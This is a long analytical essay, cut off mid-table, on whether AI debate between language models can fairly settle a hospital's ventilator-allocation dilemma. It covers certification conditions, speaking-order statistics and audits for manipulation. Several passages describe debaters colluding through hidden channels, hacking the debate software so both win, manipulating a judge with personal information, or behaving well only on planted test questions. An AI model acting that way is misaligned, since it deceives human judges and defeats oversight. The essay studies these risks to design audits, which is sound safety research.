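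Rawls thinks this is clearly wrong. If Matthew were a drummer who did not care whether Luke played, the same method would let him play whenever he liked. The method includes no moral judgement about the position from which they should bargain. The original position is meant to supply that judgement, and Rawls says openly that he wants to define it "so that we get the desired solution".

Choosing a procedure on moral grounds does not necessarily create an independent standard for its outcome. Gamblers have a moral reason to insist that bets are voluntary, but that reason does not determine who should win. Estlund likewise allows that someone could have no standard for judging a procedure's results and still choose it because it treats people as equals.

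Some conditions for a fair debate also decide the question being debated. Suppose the hospital tells the judge to ignore when each patient arrived, because a fair judge would treat them alike. This gives Cameron and colleagues the answer they argued for, even though it sounds like a rule about procedure. Giving each debater the same number of words favours neither answer, but it also gives little reason to think that the winning answer is right.

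*A Pluralist Critique of Contractarian Proceduralism* (1998) presents a similar dilemma for theories that derive justice from an imagined agreement, including those of Hobbes and Rawls. It argues that these theories are either purely procedural but not just, or just but only derivatively procedural.

### Replies from Rawls, Habermas and Peter

Rawls accepts that the conditions of the original position include moral ideas. He looks for conditions that are widely considered reasonable and that lead to principles matching people's considered judgements. If the principles conflict with those judgements, he can revise either the conditions or the judgements until they fit together, a state he calls reflective equilibrium.

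Debate operators could test their conditions in the same way. If a trial debate concluded that doctors may sell a ventilator to the highest bidder, the operators might decide that the conditions were faulty. But they would then be treating the verdict as wrong even though the debate had followed the rules. Once satisfied with the conditions, they could stop checking the verdicts, though their confidence would still depend on moral judgements that did not come from the debates. Rawls also designed his procedure to choose general principles for a society, and he kept the people in it ignorant of particulars such as which of them was already using a ventilator.

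In the discourse ethics of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a moral rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free discussion. In his view, anyone who argues sincerely already accepts the conditions of such a discussion, so they are not a moral standard brought in from outside. Someone who wants to convince others by argument, for example, cannot consistently exclude them from the discussion or force them to agree.

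As Estlund describes Habermas's theory, no standard stands above political discussion, not even a standard of reason. Habermas also describes an ideal discussion in which people are fully informed, have unlimited time and are moved only by reasons. Estlund objects that if a decision is legitimate whenever an ideal discussion could have produced it, the ideal discussion is itself an independent standard for actual decisions.

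Habermas takes the requirement to carry out the procedure more seriously than Rawls did, in that he insists that people hold real discussions and criticised Rawls for letting one person work out the result alone. But his theory offers little support to AI debate in its usual form, because the patients do not have to take part, the debaters are trying to win rather than reach agreement, and a single judge decides. Even if a free discussion among everyone affected could make a moral rule valid, it would not follow that this kind of debate could.

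Fabienne Peter's "Pure Epistemic Proceduralism" (2008) defends a version of pure procedure in which a democratic decision is legitimate if the process that led to it met conditions of political and epistemic fairness. "Epistemic" here refers to how people form and test their beliefs. Discussion can be valuable as a way of doing this even if there is no independent standard for its outcome. This gives her an answer to the coin-flip objection, because tossing a coin doesn't test anyone's beliefs.

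Estlund discusses a related idea using the example of a student committee planning a school prom. Their discussion may not lead to a better prom, but it may teach them to understand the reasons for and against each plan. He accepts that this is valuable but doubts it is important enough to explain why a whole society should make its laws through discussion. The students could also learn from discussing the plans without the power to choose one. Someone who agreed with Peter could reply that people take more care when their discussion decides something. But Peter's conclusion is about when a decision is legitimate, and a legitimate decision can still be incorrect.

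### Fair, legitimate and correct verdicts

A verdict is fair if a fair debate produced it. A verdict is legitimate if people may act on it, and enforce it if necessary, because of the process that led to it. This definition follows Estlund's, which applies to decisions by a state. A verdict is correct if it gives the right answer by an independent standard.

Estlund uses a trial to show that a verdict can be legitimate but incorrect. The police search a defendant's desk illegally and find a cash machine receipt that places him near the scene of a crime. The judge excludes the receipt, and both sides agree to treat it as a fact that he was far away. Everyone involved knows this is false, but they may still rely on it in the trial. If the court acquits a guilty defendant as a result, its verdict can still be legitimate.

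People can also be correct without having the right to decide. Estlund asks experts who want political power, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Knowing the right answer about the ventilator would not give a philosopher the authority to order the doctors to follow it, and an AI system would not gain that authority by giving better moral answers than the doctors.

A fair verdict may not be legitimate either. If the law says that only a court may authorise doctors to withdraw treatment, a hospital cannot replace the court with a debate, however fair. Even a legitimate verdict may not create a duty to obey. Estlund uses the separate term "authority" for the power to create one. The doctors might be allowed to act on a verdict without having the authority to require help from a nurse who disagrees.

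The word "fair" can cause confusion because it can describe a procedure or its result. Estlund gives the example of a majority that votes to ban bicycles from public roads. The vote may be fair, but the result is unfair to cyclists if they ought to be able to use the roads. Similarly, a debate could give both sides an equal hearing and still reach a verdict that is unfair to the first patient.

Some defenders of pure procedure in politics claim only that a fair procedure makes its result legitimate. According to Charles, the most extreme version of the view is that results inherit the justice of the procedure. He notes that most people who value democracy for its procedures still think an elected dictator would be illegitimate. A hospital might similarly reject a verdict that abolished fair hearings for all future patients.

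A fair debate can still settle some questions about what to do. If the doctors are permitted either to move the ventilator or to leave it, a debate can be a fair way to choose, and the choice can be legitimate if the hospital has the right to decide this way. But if the first patient already has a claim that forbids the doctors to move the ventilator, a fair debate between two AI systems does not remove that claim.

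## If debate is a pure procedure, which fair conditions must be certified?

Anyone who wants others to accept a gambling win as fair has to show that the bets were fair. Rawls required that the bets be voluntary, have zero expected gain and involve no cheating, and that the background circumstances be fair. If debate about values is a pure procedure, its operators similarly have to certify the conditions of the debate.

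Zero expected gain means that neither debater should have an advantage over the other, including from speaking first or second. The rule against cheating forbids the debaters from colluding or using a channel the judge cannot see. A fair background requires a neutrally worded question, an advocate for every serious position, and a fairly chosen judge who is open to both sides.

Voluntariness is harder to apply here, because the two patients have not chosen to take part. The nearest equivalent would be for them or their families to accept the rules before anyone knows which side will win, but an unconscious patient can't do that. The hospital could at least ask a patients' group to approve the rules in advance, and keep a dated record of the approval.

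| Condition | Evidence that would certify it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Equally able debaters | Each wins about half of many debates in which both argue every position | An outside tester who can run the debaters |
| No advantage from speaking order | Second speakers win about half of many debates in which every position goes second equally often | Anyone with the transcripts and verdicts |
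| No collusion or hidden channel | Records of rewards and of everything each debater received and sent | An auditor with access to the operators' computers |
| Neutral framing | Each position wins equally often when the wording changes | Anyone with the full instructions who can rerun the debates |
| All serious positions represented | A list that people on different sides drew up before the debate | Patients' representatives, doctors and ethicists |
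| A fairly chosen, open judge | A record of the selection, and of the judge's opinion before, during and after the debate | Representatives of both sides |

Much of this evidence comes from running many test debates, just as an inspector might roll a die hundreds of times before anyone bets on it. The hospital would also need a record showing that the actual debate used the same debaters, rules and kind of judge as the tests.

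### Equal debaters and equal turns, but not equal positions

A fair debate does not have to give each position a 50% chance of winning. If one position has better reasons behind it, a debate that still gave both an equal chance would be no more responsive to reasons than a coin toss.

Suppose debaters A and B argue four times about whether the doctors may move the ventilator, and the judge sides with moving it every time.

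| Debate | First speaker | Second speaker | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, for moving | B, against | A, speaking first |
| 2 | A, against | B, for moving | B, speaking second |
| 3 | B, for moving | A, against | B, speaking first |
| 4 | B, against | A, for moving | A, speaking second |

Each debater wins two of the four debates, and the first and second speakers also win two each, but the side in favour of moving wins all four. An auditor who saw only debates 1 and 3, in which that side spoke first, might wrongly conclude that speaking first is an advantage.

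### Testing for an advantage from speaking order

Suppose an auditor has 290 debates in which every position goes second equally often. If speaking order makes no difference, the second speaker should win about 145 of them. The count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(290 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 8.5. About 95% of the time it will be within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, or 145 ± 16.7. A fair procedure would give a count outside roughly 128 to 162 less than one time in 20, so such a count is evidence of bias at the 5% level.

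A count inside that range is much weaker evidence that the procedure is fair. The auditor would miss the bias about 8% of the time if second speakers had a 60% chance of winning, but about 64% of the time if they had a 55% chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller advantage, the auditor would need about 780 debates. Even exactly 145 wins would be compatible with a true win rate from 44% to 56%.

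To certify fairness, the auditor should first decide how large an advantage to tolerate, then run enough debates to rule out a larger one. Ruling out an advantage of more than 2.5 percentage points would take about 1,540 debates, even if the wins split evenly.

The calculation also treats the debates as independent. If each question comes up twice, the same position goes second both times, and the judge always favours the same position, then the second speaker's wins come in twos. The range consistent with chance then widens to about 121 to 169. If six pairs of debaters are tested independently, and each test has a 5% chance of falling outside the range by luck, there is a 26% chance that at least one will.

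Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran 290 debates for each of six pairs of debaters, using 145 questions without known answers. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue with a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was the only judge. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words.

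When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won far more than 145 debates in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, five of the six. Carro and colleagues attribute this to the second speaker having an extra chance to attack and the last word, which the opponent cannot answer.

However, the second speakers may have won partly because of the positions they argued for. The first speaker chose a side, and the second had to take the other. The researchers also told the debaters that the judge would probably disagree with the model's own view. For example, a model that put duty above retribution was told that the judge was a vindictive person who liked vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side that would suit this judge, which they rarely did without the description, so first speakers were often arguing against their own views. The real judge had no such personality,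 only instructions to be analytical and objective.

The researchers then repeated each debate with the other model choosing a side and going first. They argue that this rules out any effect of the sides, because each debater opens once and argues both positions. But when both models chose the same side, that side went first both times, as in debates 1 and 3 above.

Suppose this happened on 75 of the 145 questions, and the judge preferred the other side in 70% of those 150 debates, whatever the order. The second speaker would win 105 of them and half of the remaining 140. That makes 175 in total, well above 162, even though speaking order had no effect. The researchers could check for this by analysing only the questions on which the two models chose opposite sides, as in debates 1 and 4.

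Human judges may favour the first speaker instead. In Liu and colleagues' debates about detective stories, people identified the culprit 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The first speaker won about 60% of the time whether or not they were right, even though the second speaker had the last word. But there were only four stories, and the order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the innocent suspects in two of the stories may just have looked guiltier.

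Speaking first also seems to help when AI systems discuss a question without a separate judge. In *When Order Matters* (2026), a strong model had 21 percentage points more influence on a group's final answer when it spoke before two weaker models than after them. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes discussions of abortion, climate change and gun violence between a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral AI agent. The agents' early attitudes leaned towards whichever partisan spoke first, but by the closing remarks their attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened.

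The effect can vary a lot between models. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose the posts on which commenters disagreed most. The models picked one of five verdicts, such as that the writer was at fault or that nobody was, and stopped when they agreed or after four rounds. Unlike in AI debate, there was no judge and the models were looking for consensus.

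Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude answered first, but only about 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that each earlier vote for a verdict in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it by 9.2. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise have chosen that verdict half the time, one earlier vote would raise this to about 90%. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini but only 1.03 for Claude, so earlier votes had almost no effect on Claude.

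The direction and size of the speaking-order effect depend on the protocol and the model, so operators can't reuse a correction from someone else's experiment. Irving and colleagues anticipated that order might matter and suggested three remedies. Both debaters could write at the same time. They could hold two debates, each going first in one, with the judge deciding who did better overall, though this would double the judge's reading. Or the judge could give one side a head start, as the second player in Go gets 6.5 extra points.

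A head start requires the judge to give a score rather than just pick a winner. Suppose second speakers win 60% of otherwise balanced debates, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Operators could divide the judge's odds for the second speaker by 1.5. Confidence of 70% in the second speaker would then become 61%, while 58% would become 48%, making the first speaker the winner in that case. Irving and colleagues were unsure how to get such scores from people, although later experimenters have asked judges for probabilities.

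Operators could also toss a coin to decide who goes first. Each side's expected gain before the toss would then be zero, as Rawls requires, even if the order affects the result. But if second speakers win 60% of debates on an evenly balanced question, the toss would decide the outcome of at least one debate in five. Someone who treats debate as a pure procedure might accept this, but the verdict would depend less on the arguments.

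### Equally able debaters

AI models can differ greatly in debating skill. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment, the models also wrote their arguments at the same time, each model argued both positions, and the judge read the arguments in both orders. o3 won more than 70% of its debates overall, including 69% against GPT-4o, 61% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. If a hospital had o3 argue for moving the ventilator and Gemini 2.0 Flash argue against it, the result could depend more on which side had the better debater than on what either side argued.

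Irving and colleagues avoid this by having a system debate a copy of itself. The copies have the same general abilities but may still be unequal on a particular question. Carro and colleagues asked each model for its own view several times in different words, and treated a stable answer as the model's belief. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. So if a model believes the doctors may move the ventilator, the copy defending that view might be more persuasive than the copy opposing it.

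A separate comparison suggests the opposite. The researchers gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments written by the same model, one for that model's belief and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat generally rated the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The models may therefore have argued just as well for positions they rejected, but lost because the judge shared their beliefs or because those positions were harder to defend. An auditor can't tell which explanation is right from win rates alone, so reviewers should also rate the arguments without knowing which side the model believes or which side won.

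### Collusion and hidden channels

In the original proposal, one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to help its opponent. Irving and colleagues rejected the idea of rewarding both debaters for honesty, because they could then collude by telling lies that sounded consistent. Irving and colleagues also worried that a debater might break into the software that runs the debate and arrange for both sides to win forever.

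An auditor could check that the rewards always add up to zero and that each debater received only the question, its instructions and the transcript. The auditor would need to examine the computers directly, since operators could hide a channel by leaving it out of the published logs. Even complete logs might not be enough, because two copies of a model could coordinate on what to leave out of the debate by reasoning in the same way.

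An auditor could test for collusion by replacing one debater in some trial debates with a different model or a human expert. If the replacement regularly raised strong objections that the original debater had left out, the auditor would have reason to suspect it, although the original debater might just be less able.

This condition could be harder to certify if each debater can see the other's activations, the internal numbers a model computes while producing its output. Irving and colleagues suggest allowing this because it would make an intentional lie easy for the opponent to discover. But the debaters would then be exchanging a lot of information that the judge could not read, so an auditor would have to show that they were not using it to coordinate.

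### Framing and missing positions

A hospital could ask whether the doctors may take the ventilator away from the first patient, or whether they may give it to the patient more likely to survive. Both questions describe the same action, but the first draws attention to a loss and the second to a benefit. An auditor could randomly assign one of several wordings to each trial debate and compare how often each position wins. If the side in favor of moving the ventilator won 50% of the time under one wording and 60% under another, the auditor would need nearly 400 debates per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

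In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment, rewording changed the answer of at least one of the four models on 155 of the 300 initial questions. The researchers discarded those questions and kept the other 145. This made the models' beliefs easier to measure, but it means the debates reveal little about questions that are sensitive to wording.

Instructions to the debaters can also favour one side. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told models to emphasise empathy and understanding, the models appealed to that value 20% to 40% more, but the pattern of agreement and disagreement hardly changed. An operator could therefore influence which values come up without making the debate look unusual. Certifying neutral framing would require operators to publish the full instructions and let outsiders test alternatives.

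A debate between two answers can leave out a third. The hospital might also consider a lottery between the patients, or a trial period after which doctors would reassess the first patient. People who disagree about the case should list the possible answers before the debate, and the operators should explain why they left any out. If there are more than two serious positions, the hospital could hold several debates, but the order of the pairings might affect which position won, so that would need testing too.

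Letting debaters choose their sides could make an omission more likely. Carro and colleagues' debaters tended to choose the side that suited the judge they had heard about. Under the original rules, both debaters could give the answer they expected the judge to like, and nobody would argue for the other. Assigning sides at random and not telling the debaters who the judge is would help prevent this.

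Two copies of a model may also overlook the same considerations. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's discussions, GPT-4.1 appealed more often to personal autonomy and honest communication, while Claude and Gemini emphasized empathetic dialogue more. A hospital that used two copies of one model would get debaters of similar ability but might hear about fewer of the values at stake. It could ask other models and the patients' families for missing considerations and require the debaters to address them.

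### A judge who is open to both sides

In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment, the AI judge decided each question many times, with different debaters, arguments and speaking orders. On average, the more successful position won 85.9% of the time when the debaters took turns and 84.5% when they wrote simultaneously. Both figures are much higher than chance would produce. If the judge had tossed a coin, the more successful position would have won about 61% of 12 turn-taking debates and 58% of 24 verdicts on simultaneous ones, because one side usually wins more often than the other even by chance.

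One explanation is that the winning side had better reasons. The questions included whether a judge should take a bribe to let off a defendant who clearly committed a minor crime, and whether to mock a stranger's height in a shop to amuse your friends. A careful debate judge would always answer no to both, however skilled the debater arguing yes. Discarding questions where rewording changed a model's answer may have raised the proportion of such easy cases.

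Carro and colleagues suggest instead that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. They didn't ask for the judge's opinion before the debates, so the 85% figure doesn't show which explanation holds. Both may, since a judge may already reject bribery for the same reasons a debater then gives.

An auditor could test whether the arguments in a debate affect the verdict by removing one side's strongest reason from some transcripts. If the judge favoured moving the ventilator just as often when the debater arguing for the move never mentioned the patients' chances of survival, that argument would not have influenced the verdict. This might be because the judge already knew those chances, so the auditor should also vary the facts of the case.

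Recruiting judges who start on opposite sides would also help. If most of them reach the same verdict after the same debate, the arguments probably persuaded them. If they keep their original views, the verdict depends mainly on who the judge is.

Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment came close to this test, but it used factual questions. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 either a true or a false general belief. After the debates, it was right 93.4% of the time with the true belief and 8.1% with the false one. A prior belief can therefore produce very stable verdicts regardless of the arguments. However, a model instructed to hold a belief may be following its instructions rather than resisting persuasion. Gemini 2.5 Pro was somewhat more open to the arguments, as its accuracy with false beliefs rose from 3.5% before the debates to 20.2% afterwards.

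A judge who changes position often is not necessarily more open to reasons. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen had the models answer simultaneously and then read each other's explanations, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 0.6% of its discussions with Gemini and 3.1% of those with Claude. Gemini changed its verdict in 41% of its discussions with GPT-4.1. Yet when the models took turns, GPT-4.1 was the most likely to adopt an earlier speaker's verdict. It seems to have kept almost any answer it had already given but readily followed another model when it had not yet answered, and neither pattern shows that it was weighing the other model's reasons.

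Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for an opinion after different statements in the debate. If every new statement still changes the judge's mind near the end, the debate has not settled the question, and whoever speaks last will win. If the judge never changes position, the auditor would need the tests above to find out why.

Even an open-minded judge begins with an initial view, so how judges are selected matters. Carro and colleagues open their 2026 paper with a trial lawyers' maxim that cases are "won or lost in jury selection". If most people in a pool of judges initially favour moving the ventilator, a panel drawn at random is even more likely than a single judge to favour it at the start, because majority voting magnifies a shared leaning.

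Discussion between the judges can add to this by moving the minority toward the majority. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. If human panels behave similarly, the choice of one member could often decide the verdict.

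The hospital could treat the two positions equally by choosing equal numbers of judges who lean each way, or treat members of the public equally by drawing judges at random, so that the panel reflects public opinion. People who disagree about the ventilator may also disagree about which method is fairer. The hospital should choose the method before the case arises, because it may have an interest in freeing the ventilator. Representatives of both patients should be able to inspect the draw and object to a judge with a personal stake.

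### Which conditions have the tested protocols met?

Neither Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment nor Sachdeva and van Nuenen's used human judges, and developers have since replaced the models they tested with much stronger ones. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) fills part of this gap. Its 120 judges came from university debate teams and rated debates without knowing whether people or AI had produced them. Debates by GPT-5.4 scored 6.01 out of 7 for how clearly they expressed values. But human debates scored highest for staying focused on a central set of values, and judges preferred them on this point in 74% of direct comparisons. These ratings suggest that AI debaters can raise many values without developing a focused case for any of them. The ratings don't show which position should win or whether the conditions were fair.

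Liu and colleagues and Carro and colleagues (2026) did ask people for verdicts, but on factual questions.

| Condition | Carro and colleagues (2025) | Sachdeva and van Nuenen | Liu and colleagues | Carro and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally able debaters | Failed: o3 won over 70% | Failed: some models had more influence | Partly met: both sides passed a check of debate quality | Mostly met: the same model argued both sides |
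| No advantage from speaking order | Possibly failed when taking turns; balanced when simultaneous | Failed when taking turns; met when simultaneous | Possibly failed | Met by design: simultaneous statements, read in both orders |
| No collusion or hidden channel | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| Neutral framing | Unmeasured in the debates themselves | Partly measured: instructions changed which values came up | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
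| All serious positions represented | Unmeasured: two positions per question | Unmeasured: five possible verdicts | Unmeasured: two suspects per story | Unmeasured: two answers per question |
| Fairly chosen, open judge | Unmeasured: one AI judge with unknown prior views | No judge | Unmeasured | Partly met: the researchers measured and balanced prior beliefs |

A hospital could already meet the first two conditions fairly well by using two copies of one model, assigning the sides at random, having both copies write at the same time, and showing the judges the statements in both orders. An auditor could confirm all of this from the records. Ruling out collusion would require inspecting the systems much more closely.

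The last three conditions also depend on moral judgement. People who disagree about the first patient's claim may also disagree about which wording is neutral, which positions are serious and who should judge. If they cannot agree on these beforehand, the hospital can certify that it followed its own rules, but not that the rules were fair.

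## How would manipulation of the judge show under each model?

The conditions for a fair debate cover unequal debaters, hidden channels and biased wording, but operators also have to detect manipulation of the judge. Its signs depend on where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and on whether debate is a perfect, imperfect or pure procedure.

### Manipulation and persuasion

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with coercion and with rational persuasion, which changes people's minds by giving them good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups, which describe it as bypassing a person's reasoning, as tricking them into faulty beliefs, emotions or reasons, or as applying pressure that falls short of coercion.

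People usually notice when someone is nagging them or trying to make them feel guilty, but most would still call it manipulation. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, however, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. If manipulation does have to be hidden, an auditor could look for whatever the judge did not know about.

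Auditors can't identify manipulation just by looking for appeals to emotion either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of graphic warnings about smoking, which are not obviously manipulative even if they tell smokers nothing new. A debater who describes what losing the ventilator would mean for the first patient may be helping the judge understand the stakes.

A debater can manipulate a judge even with good reasons. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) argues that manipulators care whether a reason works rather than whether it is good, so they use good reasons when those work best. A debater trained only to win fits this description even if everything it says is true and relevant. Debate relies on the opponent to ensure that good reasons win anyway.

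An AI system's intentions are also hard to establish. Irving and Askell point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system trained on human judgements might mislead people without meaning to, because it may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people prefer. Asking how a statement affects the judge is therefore more useful for an audit than asking what the debater was trying to do.

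Suppose a debater tells the judge that the new patient has an 80% chance of survival, and the judge becomes more willing to move the ventilator. If a figure of 20% would have made the judge less willing, the debater has persuaded the judge with a reason. If the judge would have reacted the same way to either figure because of how the debater presented it, the debater has probably manipulated the judge.

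### One manipulated debate under three models

Suppose the hospital hides the judge's identity from the debaters. The debater arguing for moving the ventilator finds out anyway, and learns that the judge's father died waiting for an intensive care bed. It words its case to make the judge feel personally to blame for the new patient's danger. Everything it says is true. The judge decides that the doctors may move the ventilator, but would have decided the opposite if the debater had known nothing about the judge.

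If debate is a perfect procedure, it guarantees a correct verdict, so a wrong verdict means that one of the assumptions behind the guarantee is false. In the same way, if the person cutting a cake ends up with the largest piece, the others cannot have chosen freely or seen the pieces properly. In debate, the false assumption is that the judge's answers to the smaller questions stay fixed throughout. A judge who changed an answer for a good reason would also break this assumption, so a changed answer shows only that the guarantee no longer applies, not that the judge was manipulated.

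The hospital has no answer key to check the verdict against, but it can repeat the debate. A perfect procedure cannot give opposite verdicts on the same question by the same standard, so a single contradiction would show that this one is not perfect. If the manipulation worked in one debate in 20, the hospital would need 59 debates to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. If it worked every time, the verdicts would all agree and repeating the debate would not reveal the manipulation.

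If debate is an imperfect procedure, one wrong verdict is weak evidence of manipulation, because honest debates also go wrong. But manipulation makes a verdict for the side it favours weaker evidence that that side is right. Suppose the judge is normally right 75% of the time, and manipulation makes a verdict for moving the ventilator 15 percentage points more likely whether or not it is right. The judge would then choose the move in 90% of cases where it is right and 40% where it is wrong. A verdict for the move would raise the probability that it is right from 50% to 69%, instead of 75%. A verdict against the move would raise the probability that it is wrong from 50% to 86%, because the judge reached that verdict despite the manipulation.

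If debate is a pure procedure, there is no independent standard that the verdict could fail to meet. The hospital can object only that the debater broke a condition of the procedure by using information it should not have had. That is enough to void the verdict, even if a fair debate would have ended the same way. Similarly, if Ann bets on heads and secretly uses a coin with two heads, she has no right to Ben's £100, even if a fair coin would also have landed heads.

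Under the pure model, the verdicts in the table below can only look right or wrong to someone who already has an opinion.

| Debate | Verdict | If debate is imperfect | If debate is pure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Right | The procedure worked | The verdict stands |
| Clean | Wrong | An honest error, which an appeal might correct | The verdict stands, and the person who thinks it wrong has no grounds for complaint |
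| Manipulated | Right | The answer is correct, but the verdict is weaker evidence for it | The verdict is void, however right it looks |
| Manipulated | Wrong | An error that an audit might trace to the manipulation | The verdict is void because of the breach, not because it looks wrong |

The two models differ most when a manipulated debate reaches the right verdict. A hospital that wanted only correct answers could keep the verdict if other evidence supported it, while one that relied on pure procedure would have to hold the debate again and might get the opposite verdict.

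### Auditing planted questions

If debate is an imperfect procedure, an auditor can mix questions with known answers into the hospital's ordinary debates. Suppose debaters A and B argue 200 such questions, each defending the wrong answer in 100 of them, and the judge makes 40 errors. Each error is a win for the debater defending the wrong answer, so if the errors favour neither debater, each should get about 20 of these wins.

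| Debater defending the wrong answer | Debates | Errors expected if they favour neither debater | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | About 20 | 31 |
| B | 100 | About 20 | 9 |

The judge is right 80% of the time whether its errors split evenly between the debaters, 20 to 20, or favour A by 31 to 9, so overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. With the uneven split, A wins 31% of debates when it is wrong, rather than 20%, and 91% when it is right, rather than 80%. Something is moving verdicts towards A by 11 percentage points, whichever side it argues.

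Chance is unlikely to explain this split. If each error were equally likely to favour either debater, the number favouring A would average 20, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.2. The observed 31 is about 3.5 standard deviations above that average, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance in about one audit in 1,500. An auditor using the 5% significance level would treat a split of 27 to 13, or more uneven, as evidence of steering.

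If a judge is normally right 80% of the time, the 8.6-point effect of manipulation that Liu and colleagues found would split 40 errors about 29 to 11. An audit with that many errors would detect the effect about three times in four.

A split of 31 to 9 could also have causes other than manipulation:

- A may simply be the better debater, and so win more often on both sides.
- Speaking order or wording may have favoured A, which the auditor could check by swapping the debaters and repeating the debates.
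- A may have had more plausible wrong answers to defend. Exchanging the sides on each question would test this too.
- A may have believed some of the wrong answers, which would have made it more persuasive, judging by *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. It could then have misled the judge while being sincere.
- Several errors may come from the same misunderstanding. If the 40 errors came in groups of four that always favoured the same debater, the standard deviation would double, and a split of 31 to 9 would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

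To find out whether A manipulated the judge, the auditor has to look at what changed the verdicts. Reviewers who don't know the right answers could mark passages in A's statements that are irrelevant to the question. One group of new judges could then read the debates with those passages removed, while a second group read versions with equally long, harmless passages removed. If errors in A's favour decreased only in the first group, the irrelevant passages were probably causing them.

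The audit could also miss manipulation if the debaters are copies of one model, because both may manipulate the judge equally well and the errors could split 20 to 20. The auditor would then have to look for an increase in the total number of errors, for example by comparing the debates with ones from earlier in training. Even that would fail if the debaters could recognise planted questions and behaved well only on those.

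The planted questions would mostly be factual, since those have known answers. A debater who exploits a judge's feelings about a dead father might have no use for them on a question about survival rates. Irving and Askell suggest comparing a judge's verdicts with those of a group that had more time to think, which could work on questions about values. If the group disagreed with the judge mainly when A won, the auditor would have reason to examine A's statements, although the group could be wrong too.

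### The disclosure test

If debate is a pure procedure, an auditor has no errors to count. The auditor could instead tell the judge afterwards how the debate was won and ask whether the judge still upholds the verdict. In the ventilator case, the judge would learn that the debater knew about the death of the judge's father and worded its arguments to exploit it. If the judge then withdrew the verdict, the influence probably worked only because the judge didn't know about it.

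The test works best for hidden influence. A judge who had already noticed the debater trying to make them feel guilty would learn little from the disclosure, and might still feel guilty enough to uphold the verdict. A judge who has announced a verdict may also be reluctant to take it back.

A withdrawal can also be misleading. People may lose confidence in any decision after hearing how someone prepared to influence them, even if the preparation was harmless. The auditor should therefore give equally detailed disclosures about clean debates and see how often judges withdraw those verdicts. New judges could also read the same transcript, half with the disclosure and half without. If 60% favoured the move without the disclosure and 40% with it, the auditor would need about 97 judges in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But new judges would not have the first judge's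 family history, so a transcript that manipulated the first judge might not affect them.

The test seems to bring back an independent standard, because what the judge would decide with full information does not depend on what happened in the debate. If that decision is the right answer, a real debate is only an imperfect way of finding it. This is Estlund's objection to ideal discussions.

A defender of pure procedure could reply that the test checks consent rather than correctness. Medical ethicists commonly hold that manipulation can invalidate a patient's consent, and they don't have to show that the patient chose the wrong treatment. Likewise, a gambler who learns that the coin had two heads can reject the bet without claiming that they deserved to win.

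This reply works only if the hospital limits what it discloses to the judge and what it does next. If the auditor tells the judge only how the debate was won, and the hospital voids any verdict the judge withdraws and holds a new debate, the test is another condition of a fair procedure. If the auditor also supplies arguments that the debaters left out, and the hospital adopts whatever the judge now thinks, the hospital is treating the judge's informed opinion as an independent standard.

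Deciding which influences are improper is a further difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, making people feel guilty may not be manipulative if what they plan to do is seriously wrong. In the example, the judge may have had good reason to feel some guilt about leaving the new patient without a ventilator if doing so would be seriously wrong. Otherwise, the debater made the judge feel guilty for no good reason. The auditor cannot tell which is true without knowing the answer to the question under debate. Operators who believe there is no answer before the verdict therefore cannot define manipulation as producing excessive guilt or bad reasons. They need rules that do not depend on the answer, such as a ban on giving debaters personal information about the judge. The disclosure test can help enforce such rules.

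### Can people tell when an AI system is steering them?

Judges could report manipulation if they noticed it, but there is evidence that people notice very little. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

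| Persuader | Average change in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
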